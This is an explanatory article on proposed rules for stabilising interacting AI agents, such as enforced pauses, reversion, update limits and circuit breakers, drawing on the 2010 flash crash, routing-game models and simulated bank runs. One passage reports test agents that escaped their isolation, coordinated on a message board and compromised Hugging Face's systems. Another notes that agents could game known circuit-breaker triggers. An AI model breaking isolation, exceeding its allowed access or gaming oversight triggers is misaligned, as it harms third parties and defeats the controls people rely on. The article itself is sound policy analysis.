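# Rules for stabilising interacting agents in safety-critical systems: pauses, reversion and limits on interaction

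## What are these rules, and which systems are they meant for?

Rules for stabilising interacting agents are requirements that a regulator could place on groups of automated systems whose actions affect one another. They address failures in which every system works as its designer intended but the group still swings out of control or collapses. The main candidates are compulsory pauses, a return to earlier behaviour, control over when the systems change, and limits on how many of them interact and how often. Stock exchanges have paused trading under such rules for decades. For AI agents, the rules are still mostly proposals, and one of the main statements of them, published in February 2025, is only a paragraph long.

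### Agents, adaptive agents and multi-agent systems

An agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person approving each step. One example is the software in an electric car charger. The owner plugs the car in at six in the evening and wants a full battery by seven the next morning, as cheaply as possible, and the software chooses the charging hours. The rule it uses to choose them is its strategy. This strategy is fixed if the charger always keeps to the same timetable. A charger that tracks prices and revises its timetable is an adaptive agent, which means its strategy changes in response to what happens, including what other agents do. Any change in strategy is an update, whether it came from learning or from a new version installed by the manufacturer.

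One charger makes no difference to the grid, but a few hundred thousand form a multi-agent system, meaning a set of agents whose actions affect one another. The chargers never send each other messages, but they draw on the same wires and react to the same prices. If electricity becomes cheap at 10pm, they all wait until then and switch on in the same second. If the supplier responds by making 10pm more expensive and midnight cheaper, the adaptive chargers move to midnight and the surge happens then instead, even though no charger has malfunctioned.

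Britain already regulates this case. *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2021) require a charge point to wait for a random delay, normally of up to 600 seconds, before it acts. It must also support delays of up to 1,800 seconds, and an operator must be able to change the maximum over a network. The Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2021) lists grid stability as one purpose of the rules. The delay keeps chargers from all acting at the same moment without changing which hours each one selects.

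Engineers call a system safety-critical when its failure can kill or injure people, or seriously damage property or the environment. Power grids and air traffic control are examples. Financial markets fit this definition less well, since a crash injures nobody directly, but they dominate the discussion because regulators have tried some of these rules there.

Few AI agents work in groups of this kind so far. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted companies in mid-2026 for *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, and found that they rarely connect agents to one another on purpose. Most used agents as productivity tools for their own staff, or gave them narrow customer-service jobs in which often only one agent is active at a time. But groups can also form without anyone planning them. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*,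 recounts that in July 2026 some 1,200 OpenAI agents under test, which were meant to be isolated from one another, found a way to communicate and organised a message board. About 700 of them went on to compromise the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The episode is evidence of unplanned interaction at scale, but not of the swings and collapses that the stabilising rules are meant to address.

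### The proposal of February 2025

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) surveys how groups of AI agents can go wrong. It sorts the failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and names seven conditions that make them more likely. One is "destabilising dynamics", in which agents that keep adapting to one another can fall into feedback loops, endless cycles or chaos, or switch abruptly from one pattern of behaviour to another. The report's best-known example is the 2010 flash crash, in which fast trading programs amplified a fall in US share prices. When the report came out, its publisher, the Cooperative AI Foundation, said in a summary titled *New Report* that most of the dynamics the report describes had not yet emerged among advanced AI agents.

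Adaptive agents get special attention in the report because they add variables to the mathematics. When strategies are fixed, only the agents' actions and the state of their surroundings change. When agents adapt, their strategies change too, in ways that depend on the learning algorithm and its settings, such as the learning rate, which determines how far a single new experience shifts the strategy. This creates more ways for instability to arise. It also gives a regulator more ways to intervene, because a rule can act on the strategies or the speed at which they change, as well as on the actions.

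Hammond and colleagues suggest that the law could require mechanisms to monitor and stabilise multi-agent systems in "safety-critical areas", a term they do not define in that paragraph. They give two examples of such mechanisms. An enforced pause temporarily stops the systems from interacting. For the chargers, the grid operator would freeze all automatic switching once the swings in load passed a set size. Reversion returns agents to an earlier strategy when the system's behaviour goes outside its bounds, so the chargers would drop this week's learned timetable and go back to last month's.

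They propose three further measures only for "the most important systems", and more tentatively, saying there "might even be a need" for them. A regulator could control the timing of model updates. It could limit the size and frequency of learning updates, so that a charger, for example, might shift its start time by no more than ten minutes a week. Or it could limit the number of agents that interact, either with a technical cap or with something like a congestion charge for drivers entering a crowded city.

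The timing measure is called "(de)synchronisation", which covers both synchronising changes and staggering them. If all the chargers adopt a new timetable on the same night, they may produce one large surge, but if they adopt it a few at a time, the early ones adapt to a population that is about to change. The paragraph gives no guidance on which option a regulator should prefer, or when.

The paragraph also doesn't specify a threshold, a length of pause or who would measure what, and it reports no test on agents of any kind. Its only precedent is the halt in trading during the flash crash. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that research on these dynamics has mostly studied small, abstract games with simple algorithms. The rest of the paragraph is about documentation. "Model cards", the usual fact sheets for AI models, describe a single system that its developer froze before release. Hammond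 and colleagues therefore want to add "ecosystem graphs", which map how models and products depend on one another, and "reward reports", which record what a learning system optimises as it changes.

The agents now in use can adapt in a way that limits on learning updates would not cover. An agent built on a large language model runs in a loop of planning, acting and observing the result. Reid and colleagues point out that this loop lets the agent change its strategy in the middle of a task. The underlying model need not change, so a regulator would first have to decide what counts as an update.

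A rule that responds to trouble may not calm the system. *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a simulation in which agents with a very basic learning rule face a regulator that reacts late. When the regulator could learn too, runaway outcomes fell from 32% to 20%, but oscillating ones rose from 32% to 40%. With only 50 runs, the effect is suggestive but not statistically conclusive. The simulated agents also do not communicate or reason strategically, so we can infer little about real agents from the percentages. Still, the results raise the possibility that a regulator would reduce one form of instability while increasing another.

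### Tiered circuit breakers, delays and rollback

Ten months after the original paragraph, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a more structured version of the enforced pause in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They imagine large numbers of agents trading services in a virtual market, which its operators connect to the open internet and the real financial system only through controlled openings. Circuit breakers would automatically halt or slow activity in the market when a measured quantity crosses a set level, known as the trigger. Possible triggers include volatility, a rapid rise in how often agents transact with each other, one group of agents monopolising a resource, and the rate at which agents produce new tools.

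The response comes in tiers. At the mild end, the market raises transaction costs for particular fast-moving agents or throttles them by capping how many requests they may send in a given time. It can also apply these measures to one section of the market. At the severe end, it pauses all non-essential agent activity everywhere. A halt automatically sends the anomaly for analysis, and full operation resumes only after someone has classified it and, if necessary, contained it.

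The graduated response and the condition for restarting both improve on the paragraph by Hammond and colleagues, but the restart condition is also risky. Stock exchanges commonly reopen after a fixed interval, but this market would stay shut until someone had diagnosed the problem, which could take a long time with thousands of interacting agents. Tomašev and colleagues put no numbers on their triggers and do not define "non-essential". Elsewhere in the design they add emergency powers, including quarantining agents, setting strict resource quotas, and switching off the tools agents use to modify themselves. The last of these amounts to a ban on one kind of update. They also suggest a very small tax on each interaction. They stress that all of this is meant for a future network of agents, not the present one.

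A surge like the chargers' at midnight can also happen among customers. Reid and colleagues describe a market for insurance or energy with a few sellers and many shopping agents. When one seller lowers its price slightly, the agents switch to it in large numbers. The seller responds to the surge by raising its price, the agents move to the next-cheapest seller, which raises its price too, and the cycle continues.

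Reid and colleagues list two controls against this. The first, which they class as prevention, is a mandatory delay between an agent's decision and its effect in the market. The second, which they class as recovery, is monitoring of the whole population, with tiered circuit breakers that pause or slow activity once a failure is under way. If a circuit breaker protects a shared resource, they say participants must not know its triggers, or their agents will learn to game them. Stock exchanges publish their triggers, so keeping them secret would be a considerable departure. They do not prescribe any of these controls, but offer them as a repertoire for organisations to choose from.

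Reversion, which changes what an agent will do next, is easy to confuse with rollback, which undoes what it has already done. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), every tool with a reversible effect should come with a compensating action, such as a refund for a payment, which a circuit breaker can carry out by itself. Reversion can be possible even when rollback isn't. For example, a charger can return to last month's timetable even though the current it drew last night can't be put back.

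The nearest legal model for reversion comes from road vehicles. The British Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating* explains that UN Regulation No. 156 covers vehicle software updates and the systems that manage them. Zastrow (2021), in slides for the carmaker Stellantis, lists a requirement that a vehicle can restore its previous software version after a failed update. This requirement would not cover an update that installs correctly but makes traffic worse in combination with other cars.

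The table compares the five measures from the original paragraph with two that the later proposals add.

| Measure | What it acts on | When it acts | Closest existing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced pause | Actions | After a trigger | Halts in stock trading |
| Strategy reversion | Strategies | After behaviour leaves set bounds | Restoring a vehicle's earlier software after a failed update |
| Synchronised or staggered updates | Timing of changes in strategy | Before trouble starts | Random delay on UK charge points, though it spreads actions and not updates |
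| Limits on the size and frequency of updates | Strategies, and the pace at which they change | Before trouble starts | Verification of vehicle software updates, which is a check and not a cap |
| Limits on the number of interacting agents | Numbers | Before trouble starts | Road congestion charges |
| Throttles and higher transaction costs | Frequency of actions | After a trigger, on selected agents | Financial transaction taxes, though these apply at all times |
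| Transaction delays | Timing of actions | Before trouble starts | Random delay on UK charge points |

The pause and the congestion charge have precedents that serve much the same purpose as the proposed rules. The measures that act on strategies and updates, which target adaptation most directly, have only loosely similar precedents.

### Who imposes the rule, and on what

A stop imposed by an authority differs from one that a company chooses, even if users see the same outage. Perez gives examples of both from the summer of 2026. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request under voluntary agreements, though it protested. When OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face's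 own staff and software stopped them. Only the order to Anthropic had the force of law, and it governed who could use a model, not how agents interact.

The same distinction applies to legislation. The EU AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk AI system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". This rule covers one system at a time, so it would let someone switch off a faulty charger. But no charger is faulty in the midnight surge, and stopping one maker's products would leave all the others surging. Perez similarly says of AI agents in general that stopping them in one place may leave the activity running elsewhere. In September 2026, heads of AI companies called for developers to "pace the frontier", but those appeals concern how fast developers build more capable models, whereas an enforced pause applies to agents already at work.

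Some of the measures in the table, such as a limit on the size of updates, bind each agent separately but are meant to steady the group. A pause across a whole market, however, requires somebody with the power to stop other people's agents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats that power as a right held by a particular person or body, and describes a breaker that suspends a whole class of agents as a kill switch. Reid and colleagues likewise assign both delays and population-wide circuit breakers to the market's shared infrastructure, which no single company deploying agents there controls. A charger company could randomise its own start times, but it could not make its competitors do the same. If it acted alone, its customers would wait longer for cheap electricity and the surge would still happen.

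## Why do systems of adapting agents become unstable?

A group of adapting agents becomes unstable when its combined reaction to a problem is bigger than the problem. This happened when the car chargers all moved from 10pm to midnight. Testing one charger could not reveal the fault, because a single charger that moves to midnight does save money and relieve the grid.

### Feedback loops, cycles, chaos and abrupt shifts

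In a runaway feedback loop, an action changes the surroundings in a way that prompts more of the same action. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) gives the example of Silicon Valley Bank, whose depositors asked for more than $40 billion in a single day in March 2023. Each withdrawal made sense on its own, but together they forced the bank to sell assets faster, which weakened it and gave the remaining depositors more reason to leave. In the 2010 flash crash, selling similarly led to more selling.

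In a cycle, the group keeps returning to the same states and never settles. Hammond and colleagues point to Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings. A single Q-learning program will find the best strategy under modest conditions, but several can cycle as each adapts to the others. A cycle may be harmless in itself but still cause problems for a system that relies on the agents settling. In a second-price auction, for instance, the winner pays the runner-up's bid, so bidders have no reason to bid anything other than what the item is worth to them. When automated bidders adapt to one another, their bids can fail to settle at those values, and the auction loses the truthful bidding that its designers chose it for.

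Systems of adapting agents can also become chaotic. They follow exact rules but are still unpredictable, because tiny differences in the starting point grow until a forecast is useless. This can happen with just two players learning rock-paper-scissors against each other. Hammond and colleagues cite work suggesting that chaos can become the norm as the number of learning agents grows, but in February 2025 they knew of no case of it in the most advanced AI systems. One of the few demonstrations they found with large models runs OpenAI's GPT-4V, which reads images, in a loop with DALL-E 3, which draws them. Whether the output stays stable depends on the first input.

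In a phase transition, a small change in conditions abruptly changes a system's whole pattern of behaviour. The arrival of a few new agents can cause one, and so can an adjustment to a single setting. For example, changing how often learning agents try something new can alter the number of stable outcomes in a game.

### Two roads into town

Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, study a very simple system in which cycles, chaos and abrupt shifts all appear. Suppose many cars drive into town every morning, and a navigation agent in each car picks one of two roads. N is the total traffic, in thousands of cars, and x is the share of it on road one. The delay on each road is proportional to its traffic. It is αNx minutes on road one and βN(1 − x) minutes on road two, so α and β are the minutes of delay that each thousand cars adds. The delays are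 equal when x = b, where b = β/(α + β). At this equilibrium, no car would gain by switching. If the roads are identical, b is one half.

The agents learn by a standard rule called multiplicative weights. Each night, every agent takes its probability of choosing a road and multiplies it by (1 − ε) once for every minute of delay on that road. It then rescales the two results so that they add up to one. Here ε, a number between 0 and 1, is the learning rate. With so many cars, the probability of choosing a road equals its share of the traffic, so the share on route one the next morning is

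x / (x + (1 − x)·exp(a(x − b))), where a = (α + β)·N·ln(1/(1 − ε)).

Here exp is the exponential function and ln the natural logarithm. The number a combines everything that strengthens the agents' reaction, namely steeply rising delays, heavy traffic and fast learning. When route one is too full, x is greater than b, the exponential is greater than one, and the share falls. When route one is too empty, the share rises. The agents therefore always correct in the right direction, and the danger is that they correct too far.

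The odds of choosing route one, x/(1 − x), make this easy to work out. The rule multiplies the odds by exp(−a(x − b)), so their logarithm falls by a(x − b). Suppose that the traffic is a small distance d away from the equilibrium. Near b, a change of d in the share changes the logarithm of the odds by d/(b(1 − b)). The next morning that difference is d/(b(1 − b)) − a·d, and converting it back into a share gives

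d × (1 − a·b(1 − b)).

The expression in brackets is the slope of the rule at the equilibrium, and each morning's error is roughly the previous morning's error times this slope. The error shrinks if the slope is between −1 and 1. Since a is positive, a·b(1 − b) must therefore be below 2. Between 1 and 2, the traffic overshoots by less each day, while above 2 the overshoot grows.

In this example, two identical roads have α = β = 1 and ln(1/(1 − ε)) = 0.02, so each minute of delay cuts a road's weight by about 2%. The slope is −0.5 when N = 150 (a = 6) and −1.5 when N = 250 (a = 10). The table shows how the traffic changes after a disturbance puts 60% of it on route one.

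| Morning | Share on route one, N = 150 | Share on route one, N = 250 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 45.2% | 35.6% |
| 2 | 52.4% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 48.8% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 50.6% | 81.0% |
| 5 | 49.7% | 16.1% |
| Long run | Settles at 50% | Alternates between about 14.5% and 85.5% |

Both columns start from the same imbalance, but the gap in delays, which the agents react to, is larger on the busier roads. With N = 150, the delays on the first morning are 90 and 60 minutes, a gap of 30. With N = 250, they are 150 and 100 minutes, a gap of 50. Once the busier system has fallen into its two-day swing, the average driver loses about 188 minutes a morning, 50% more than the 125 minutes lost at an even split, even though every agent has followed a reasonable rule.

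Chotibut and colleagues prove that the long-run average share of traffic on each road still equals the equilibrium share exactly. At N = 250 that average is 50%, so a regulator who looked only at monthly averages would see two balanced roads. To detect the swing, the regulator would have to measure how much traffic shifts from one day to the next.

### Fewer agents or smaller updates

The slope depends on N and ε only through a, so a regulator could stabilise the traffic by reducing either one. Cutting N from 250 to 150 lowers a from 10 to 6. Keeping all 250,000 cars and reducing the agents' reaction, ε, from 0.02 to 0.012 also gives a = 6, and produces the same shares as the left-hand column of the table. This is the clearest theoretical support for two of the measures that Hammond and colleagues propose, limits on the size of learning updates and limits on the number of interacting agents.

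The same formula shows that for any learning rate, however small, some level of traffic makes the system unstable. A fixed cap on updates that works for this year's population could therefore fail when the population grows, even if every agent still complies with it. Designers often make the learning rate shrink over time, which the usual guarantees for such algorithms require. But Chotibut and colleagues show that a slowly growing population can still keep the system unstable for ever. There may also be pressure to keep learning rates high, since an agent that serves its own user's short-term interest has a reason to react quickly.

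The threshold is also sharp. With the numbers in the example, it lies at N = 200. At N = 199 the traffic slowly settles, but with 1% more cars, at N = 201, it ends up swinging indefinitely between about 44% and 56%. Someone watching the roads at N = 190 would see no lasting swing to warn them that the threshold was close.

Traffic on unequal roads can stay stable at higher values of a than traffic on identical roads, but the instability that follows is worse. When 70% of the traffic belongs on route one, b(1 − b) is 0.21 and the system stays stable until a reaches about 9.5, compared with 8 for identical roads. As a rises further, the two-day swing gives way to a four-day one, and eventually to chaos. Chotibut and colleagues prove that every pair of unequal roads produces chaos once a is large enough, whereas identical roads only ever produce the two-day swing. By their definition, chaos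 means that there is a large set of starting points from which any two paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and then separate again.

In *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games*, Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2021) study a much wider family of learning rules that includes multiplicative weights. Under these rules, agents try to minimise their accumulated travel time plus a penalty that discourages extreme choices. For every rule they study, enough traffic on unequal roads leads to chaos.

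They also find that with some rules, a stable equilibrium and chaos can exist in the same system, which does not happen in the original model. With multiplicative weights, a system that passes the stability test will settle from any starting split in which both roads carry some traffic. With some other rules, whether it settles can depend on the starting split. In one example the equilibrium share is 61%. Traffic that starts with almost nobody on route one settles there, but traffic that starts with almost everybody on route one can fluctuate indefinitely. This makes it harder to certify a system as safe, because an engineer could nudge it slightly, watch it recover every time, and still not know what a large shock would do.

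### What the model leaves out

In the basic model, all the agents use the same rule and learning rate, know the previous day's delay on both roads exactly, and update on the same night. Staggered updates would weaken the joint overreaction. Total traffic is fixed, so nobody stays at home or sets off earlier when the roads are jammed. The model also has no randomness, while real learning systems have plenty. The strict mathematical definition of chaos applies only to systems without randomness.

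The model's simple roads are a lesser limitation, because Chotibut and colleagues extend their results to many routes, delays that rise along a curve, a finite number of agents, and users who differ from one another. The lack of foresight is more serious. At N = 250, a driver who always took the road that was jammed the day before would find it nearly empty and arrive in about 36 minutes, but no agent in the model notices this. A capable AI agent might well notice, and if enough agents did, the swing between roads would break up or change form. The model proves that sensible learners can destabilise each other, but its thresholds can't be relied on for agents that reason about what the others will do.

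### Many agents on a few models

Traffic swings between the two roads because the drivers react alike. If 40% of the 250,000 drivers never changed their habits and were split evenly between the roads, only the other 60% would contribute to the slope. It would return to −0.5 and the traffic would settle. Stability therefore depends on how many agents respond to the same signal in the same way, which may be far fewer than the total or all of them.

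Hammond and colleagues worry that if a handful of advanced models make the decisions for a vast number of agents, nearly all of those agents could buy or sell at the same moment, even if they look diverse because different companies sell them. In November 2026, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned that AI agents could speed up bank runs, and discussed traders who rely on a small group of models trained on overlapping data (EconoTimes, 2026).

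Correlated decisions can crash a market that would be stable if agents decided independently, even when the average number of sellers is the same. Suppose that each of 1,000 trading agents has a 10% chance of selling on a given day. If they decide independently, about 100 sell each day, and the number hardly ever exceeds 150. If they all run on one model and interpret the news identically, all 1,000 sell on about one day in ten and none sell on the other days, which still averages 100 a day.

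Agents that share a model do not necessarily act alike. Language models give varied answers to the same question, and researchers can test whether this variation persists in a group of agents.

### Experiments with AI investors and depositors

*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, a European Central Bank research bulletin by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (May 2026), compared two kinds of AI investor in a simulated mutual fund. Each investor chose whether to redeem or keep its shares. With bad enough underlying investments, the fund failed whatever the investors did, and with good enough ones it could survive even if everyone redeemed. In between, the outcome depended on the investors, because it made sense to keep shares if the others kept theirs and to redeem if the others redeemed.

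The investors in one group used Q-learning, and all of them redeemed, even when the fund was strong enough to survive a full run and they had no good reason to leave. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect". Redeeming always brought a small, certain return, whereas staying sometimes brought nothing because the fund defaulted. Each default an investor experienced during trial-and-error learning lowered the value it placed on staying. Once it had learned to leave, it stopped collecting the evidence that would raise that value again. Every agent learned from its own experience, as its designer intended, but the outcome was worse for all of them.

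The second group were language models, which reasoned from a written description and did not learn from payoffs. None of them redeemed when the fund was strong. In the middle range, some redeemed and others did not, although the models and their instructions were identical. Anand and colleagues used another language model to read the investors' written reasoning, and found that the investors had formed different beliefs about what the others would do. The instructions gave them no basis for choosing between two equally plausible expectations. When the researchers gave each investor its own slightly inaccurate information about the fund, the investors' beliefs became more alike and they took the same action. The Q-learning investors did not respond to such information.

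These results complicate the worry about shared models, because identical language models disagreed where agreement would have made them predictable, while simple learners with no shared reasoning redeemed together. The full study, *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the type of AI is a "first-order determinant" of financial stability. If this is right, a rule that suits one population of agents may not suit another, and a regulator would need to know which kind of agent it was dealing with. The bulletin mentions circuit breakers as a possible way to curb excessive redemptions but does not report testing them.

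Language models were less steady in experiments by Fu and colleagues. In their simulated bank run, fifteen depositors decided over twelve rounds whether to leave their money in or withdraw it. Each saw only its own position and the bank's public figures from the previous round, and could not talk to the others. The bank paid withdrawals from cash first and then by selling assets at a discount. It would have survived if the depositors had stayed, but it failed in 77% of trials. A second simulation had eight lenders whose loans to one borrower came due in waves, and 83% of those trials ended in default.

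Fu and colleagues tested seven leading models from six families, with five runs for each model, so each percentage comes from only 35 runs. The bank failed in every run with four of the seven models, so one weak model does not explain the failures. In a third simulation, fifteen investors decided whether to back a crowdfunding project that needed fourteen of them to contribute one unit of money each, and only 23% of runs failed. Hesitating over a pledge does no immediate damage to the other investors, whereas each withdrawal weakens the bank for the remaining depositors. The difference fits the idea that the banks failed more because of this feedback loop than because the models were generally unable to cooperate.

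These runs also happened without any learning update. The depositors were existing models that reacted to a worsening balance sheet, so limiting the size or frequency of updates would not have saved the bank. Restricting actions did help. The failure rate fell from 77% to 26% when depositors could form a coalition whose members committed to keep their money in and had to give notice before leaving. Among the lenders, an agreement organised by the borrower worked better than a coalition. In both cases, success depended on many participants committing early, before withdrawals began to trigger more withdrawals. The coalitions were voluntary, unlike a pause imposed by a regulator, but timing probably matters for both, so a rule that waits for clear signs of a run may act too late.

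The failure rates are weak evidence of how often real AI depositors would cause a run. Fu and colleagues deliberately set the finances near a tipping point, where the participants' choices decide the outcome, and a bank with more cash would presumably have failed less often. The wording of the instructions may also have affected the results, since Reid and colleagues note that language models are sensitive to small changes in a prompt. Records of human panics cannot provide that estimate either, because *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) argues from market experiments that language-model traders behave differently from people. The Q-learning result is also hard to apply to trading firms, whose systems are far more elaborate than a program that learns one choice by trial and error.

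The simulations therefore support the claim that current models, with no instruction to cause trouble, can bring down a bank that would have survived if they had left their deposits in place. The simulations do not yet test the fear that reliance on a few models increases the danger, because Fu and colleagues gave every participant in a run the same model and so had no mixed group for comparison. *Integrating Large Language Models in Financial Investments and Market Analysis* (2025), a survey, describes a more suitable design for a trading experiment, in which every trader runs the same model in some markets and several models compete in others. Researchers could measure how much a shared model adds to the danger by applying that design to the simulated bank and varying the share of depositors on each model between runs.

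## How does an enforced pause work?

An enforced pause keeps one round of actions from immediately provoking the next. US share markets adopted such a rule in 1988, after the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large companies, fell 22.6% in a single day in October 1987. *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers part 1*, a history by the stock exchange IEX, quotes the rule's original purpose as giving traders an "enhanced opportunity to assess information during times of extreme market movements". These circuit breakers halted the whole market in October 1997 and not again until 2020. The flash-crash halt of May 2010, which Hammond and colleagues use as their precedent, was much smaller and stopped trading in one futures contract for five seconds.

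### The parts of a pause

The contract was the E-mini, whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Investors use it to bet on the whole share market or to guard against a fall. It trades only on the electronic platform of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), which had a safeguard named Stop Logic. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, describes how it worked at the time.

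Traders often leave stop orders, which sell automatically once the price drops to a chosen level. When buyers are scarce, one stop order can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. Stop Logic measured the price move that such a chain was about to cause. If the chain would move the E-mini by more than six index points, roughly half a per cent, in either direction, the exchange's computer paused trading before the chain could finish.

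During the pause, everyone who traded the contract could still submit, change and cancel orders, but the computer did not match them. The pause lasted five seconds for the E-mini and up to 20 seconds for other contracts. Trading restarted with an auction like the one that opens each trading day, which set a starting price from the orders that had built up. Continuous trading then resumed.

The designers of a pause must choose what triggers it and whether traders can cancel orders while it lasts. Stop Logic was triggered by a predicted price move, whereas market-wide circuit breakers are triggered by a fall that has already happened. Allowing cancellations lets traders withdraw mistaken orders, but it also lets frightened buyers leave, so a pause can end with fewer buyers than it began with.

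### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The official account is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a joint report by the staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which Kirilenko and colleagues quote at length. Share prices had already been falling when, at 2:32pm New York time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against losses on shares it held. It used a program with a sales target of 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time, so it sold faster when others traded more.

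High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell many times a second, were among the early buyers, but they could hold little of what they bought. Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 such accounts and a larger group of slower intermediaries, and found that their combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of the fund's order. Shortly before the pause, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier, and the price fell further. Their programs had not malfunctioned or changed strategy, and the relationship between prices and their trading was the same as on the three previous days.

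By 2:45:28pm, unfilled buy orders totalled fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the level at the start of the day. The E-mini's price had fallen nearly 5% in three and a half minutes. Stop Logic then paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied, then rose, and was back at its pre-crash level by 2:55pm.

High trading volume can hide a shortage of buyers, because a small group of programs can trade the same contracts many times over. In testimony for CME, Duffy (2010) reported that about 5.7 million June E-mini contracts changed hands that day, 28% of them between 2pm and 3pm New York time. A trigger for AI agents would have a similar weakness if it counted their transactions without measuring how much more the system could absorb.

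Many individual shares kept falling after the E-mini recovered. Between 2:40pm and 3pm, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40pm level. Shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, traded at $39.98 at 2:46pm, one cent at 2:49pm and $39.51 at 2:50pm. These prices were possible because market makers, firms that must always offer to buy and sell, often met this duty by quoting absurd prices at which they never expected to trade. Once the serious buyers had left, automatic sell orders were filled at those prices.

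The regulators' staff blamed part of this on firms pausing their own trading. In their lessons from the day, reprinted in Misunderstood Finance's *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010), they explain that many firms had their own rules for withdrawing from a turbulent market. One firm's withdrawal makes little difference, but if many leave together, the remaining sellers have nobody to sell to. A pause imposed by the exchange avoids this because it stops buyers and sellers at the same time.

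An enforced pause has to cover every place where the agents can trade. CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th* (2010) describes three shares that kept falling after the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in them, because orders went to other exchanges. CME had an interest in showing that its own halt had worked better, but its task was also easier because the E-mini traded only on CME.

Exchanges later rolled back some of the trades, cancelling only those priced more than 60% away from a reference price. Participants told the regulators' staff that the process was not transparent. Uncertainty about cancellations can deter buyers, since someone who buys cheaply in a crash and sells at a profit may later have the purchase cancelled but not the sale.

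### Did the five seconds end the crash?

The timing suggests that the pause stopped the fall. The E-mini fell until the second the pause began and rose almost as soon as it ended. The fund still had about 40,000 contracts to sell, so the end of its selling did not cause the rise. The regulators' staff concluded that the halt showed how a pause can help restore an orderly market.

But it was a single event, and nobody can rerun it without the pause. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, add that researchers do not have the specifications of the trading programs active that day. Also, the trigger acts only when a price is about to make an extreme move, and some extreme moves would reverse without a pause.

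Aldrich and colleagues offer a rival explanation involving delayed data. At about the time the crash began, reports of trades in SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, started arriving with growing delays. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be labelled as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because they could not trust the prices they saw, and returned once they could tell which ones were old. The pause may still have been necessary for the recovery, though not sufficient, if the data feed could not have caught up without it. Aldrich and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and the regulators' staff did not consider data delays the main cause of the crash.

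The five-second pause also did not restore the link between futures and share prices. Orders for SPY on the Nasdaq exchange normally responded to changes in the E-mini price within seven or eight milliseconds, but Aldrich and colleagues found no such response after the pause until about 2:55pm. For roughly three of those minutes, buyers of SPY paid a premium over the E-mini price that reached five index points or more, for nearly the same investment. The prices had started to separate about a minute before the pause, so the pause did not cause the problem.

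What started the crash is also disputed. The US authorities later accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to it by placing large sell orders that he did not intend to complete. Aldrich and colleagues estimated that orders of the size he typically used would lower the price over the next five seconds by at most 0.0135 basis points (hundredths of a per cent), whereas the price fell by about 500 basis points before the pause. They found the regulators' original explanation, a very large sale into a nervous market, more consistent with the data, though they could not rule out that some program had reacted to Sarao's orders.

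### Halts for the whole market and for single shares

No market-wide circuit breaker was triggered on 6 May, and the regulators began to reconsider the trigger levels. The breakers now trigger when the S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% from the previous day's close. According to the broker Stake, a 7% or 13% move (Levels 1 and 2) between 9:30am and 3:25pm stops trading on all US exchanges for at least 15 minutes. A 20% move (Level 3) at any time ends trading for the day. Stake describes the triggers as moves up or down, but the halts of 1997 and 2020 all followed falls. Shearman's *Preparing for Market Disruption Circuit Breakers and Discretionary Trading Halts* (2020) counts four Level 1 halts in the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic, up to 23 March 2020.

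The current levels would have stopped the whole share market during the flash crash. SEC and CFTC staff (2010) presented slides that month showing the S&P 500 down 8.58% between 2:45pm and 2:47pm, well past Level 1. A 15-minute halt would have prevented the one-cent trade in Accenture at 2:49pm.

An index can barely move while one of its shares collapses, so regulators also introduced a pilot circuit breaker for single shares in June 2010. If a share's price moved by 10% within five minutes, trading in it stopped on all US markets for five minutes. The pilot began with companies in the S&P 500 and expanded that September.

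A weakness of this design is that a trade at an absurd price must happen before it can trigger the pause. The regulators' staff therefore suggested a "limit up/limit down" procedure, which blocks trades outside a price band but lets trading continue inside it. A one-cent order for a $40 share would not execute. They thought the band might work well with a pause, since a company's value can really change by more than the band allows. The US later adopted such a rule for single shares. EU law requires trading venues to be able to halt or constrain trading when prices move sharply over a short period.

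Officials can also decide to stop trading. Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020) explains that FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, may suspend trading in a share outside the exchanges whenever the share's main exchange halts it. Such a suspension keeps orders from going elsewhere, as they did in 2010. The President can end a 90-day suspension or an emergency order. An automatic trigger acts faster than an official and treats everyone alike, but an official can respond to a danger that the trigger doesn't measure.

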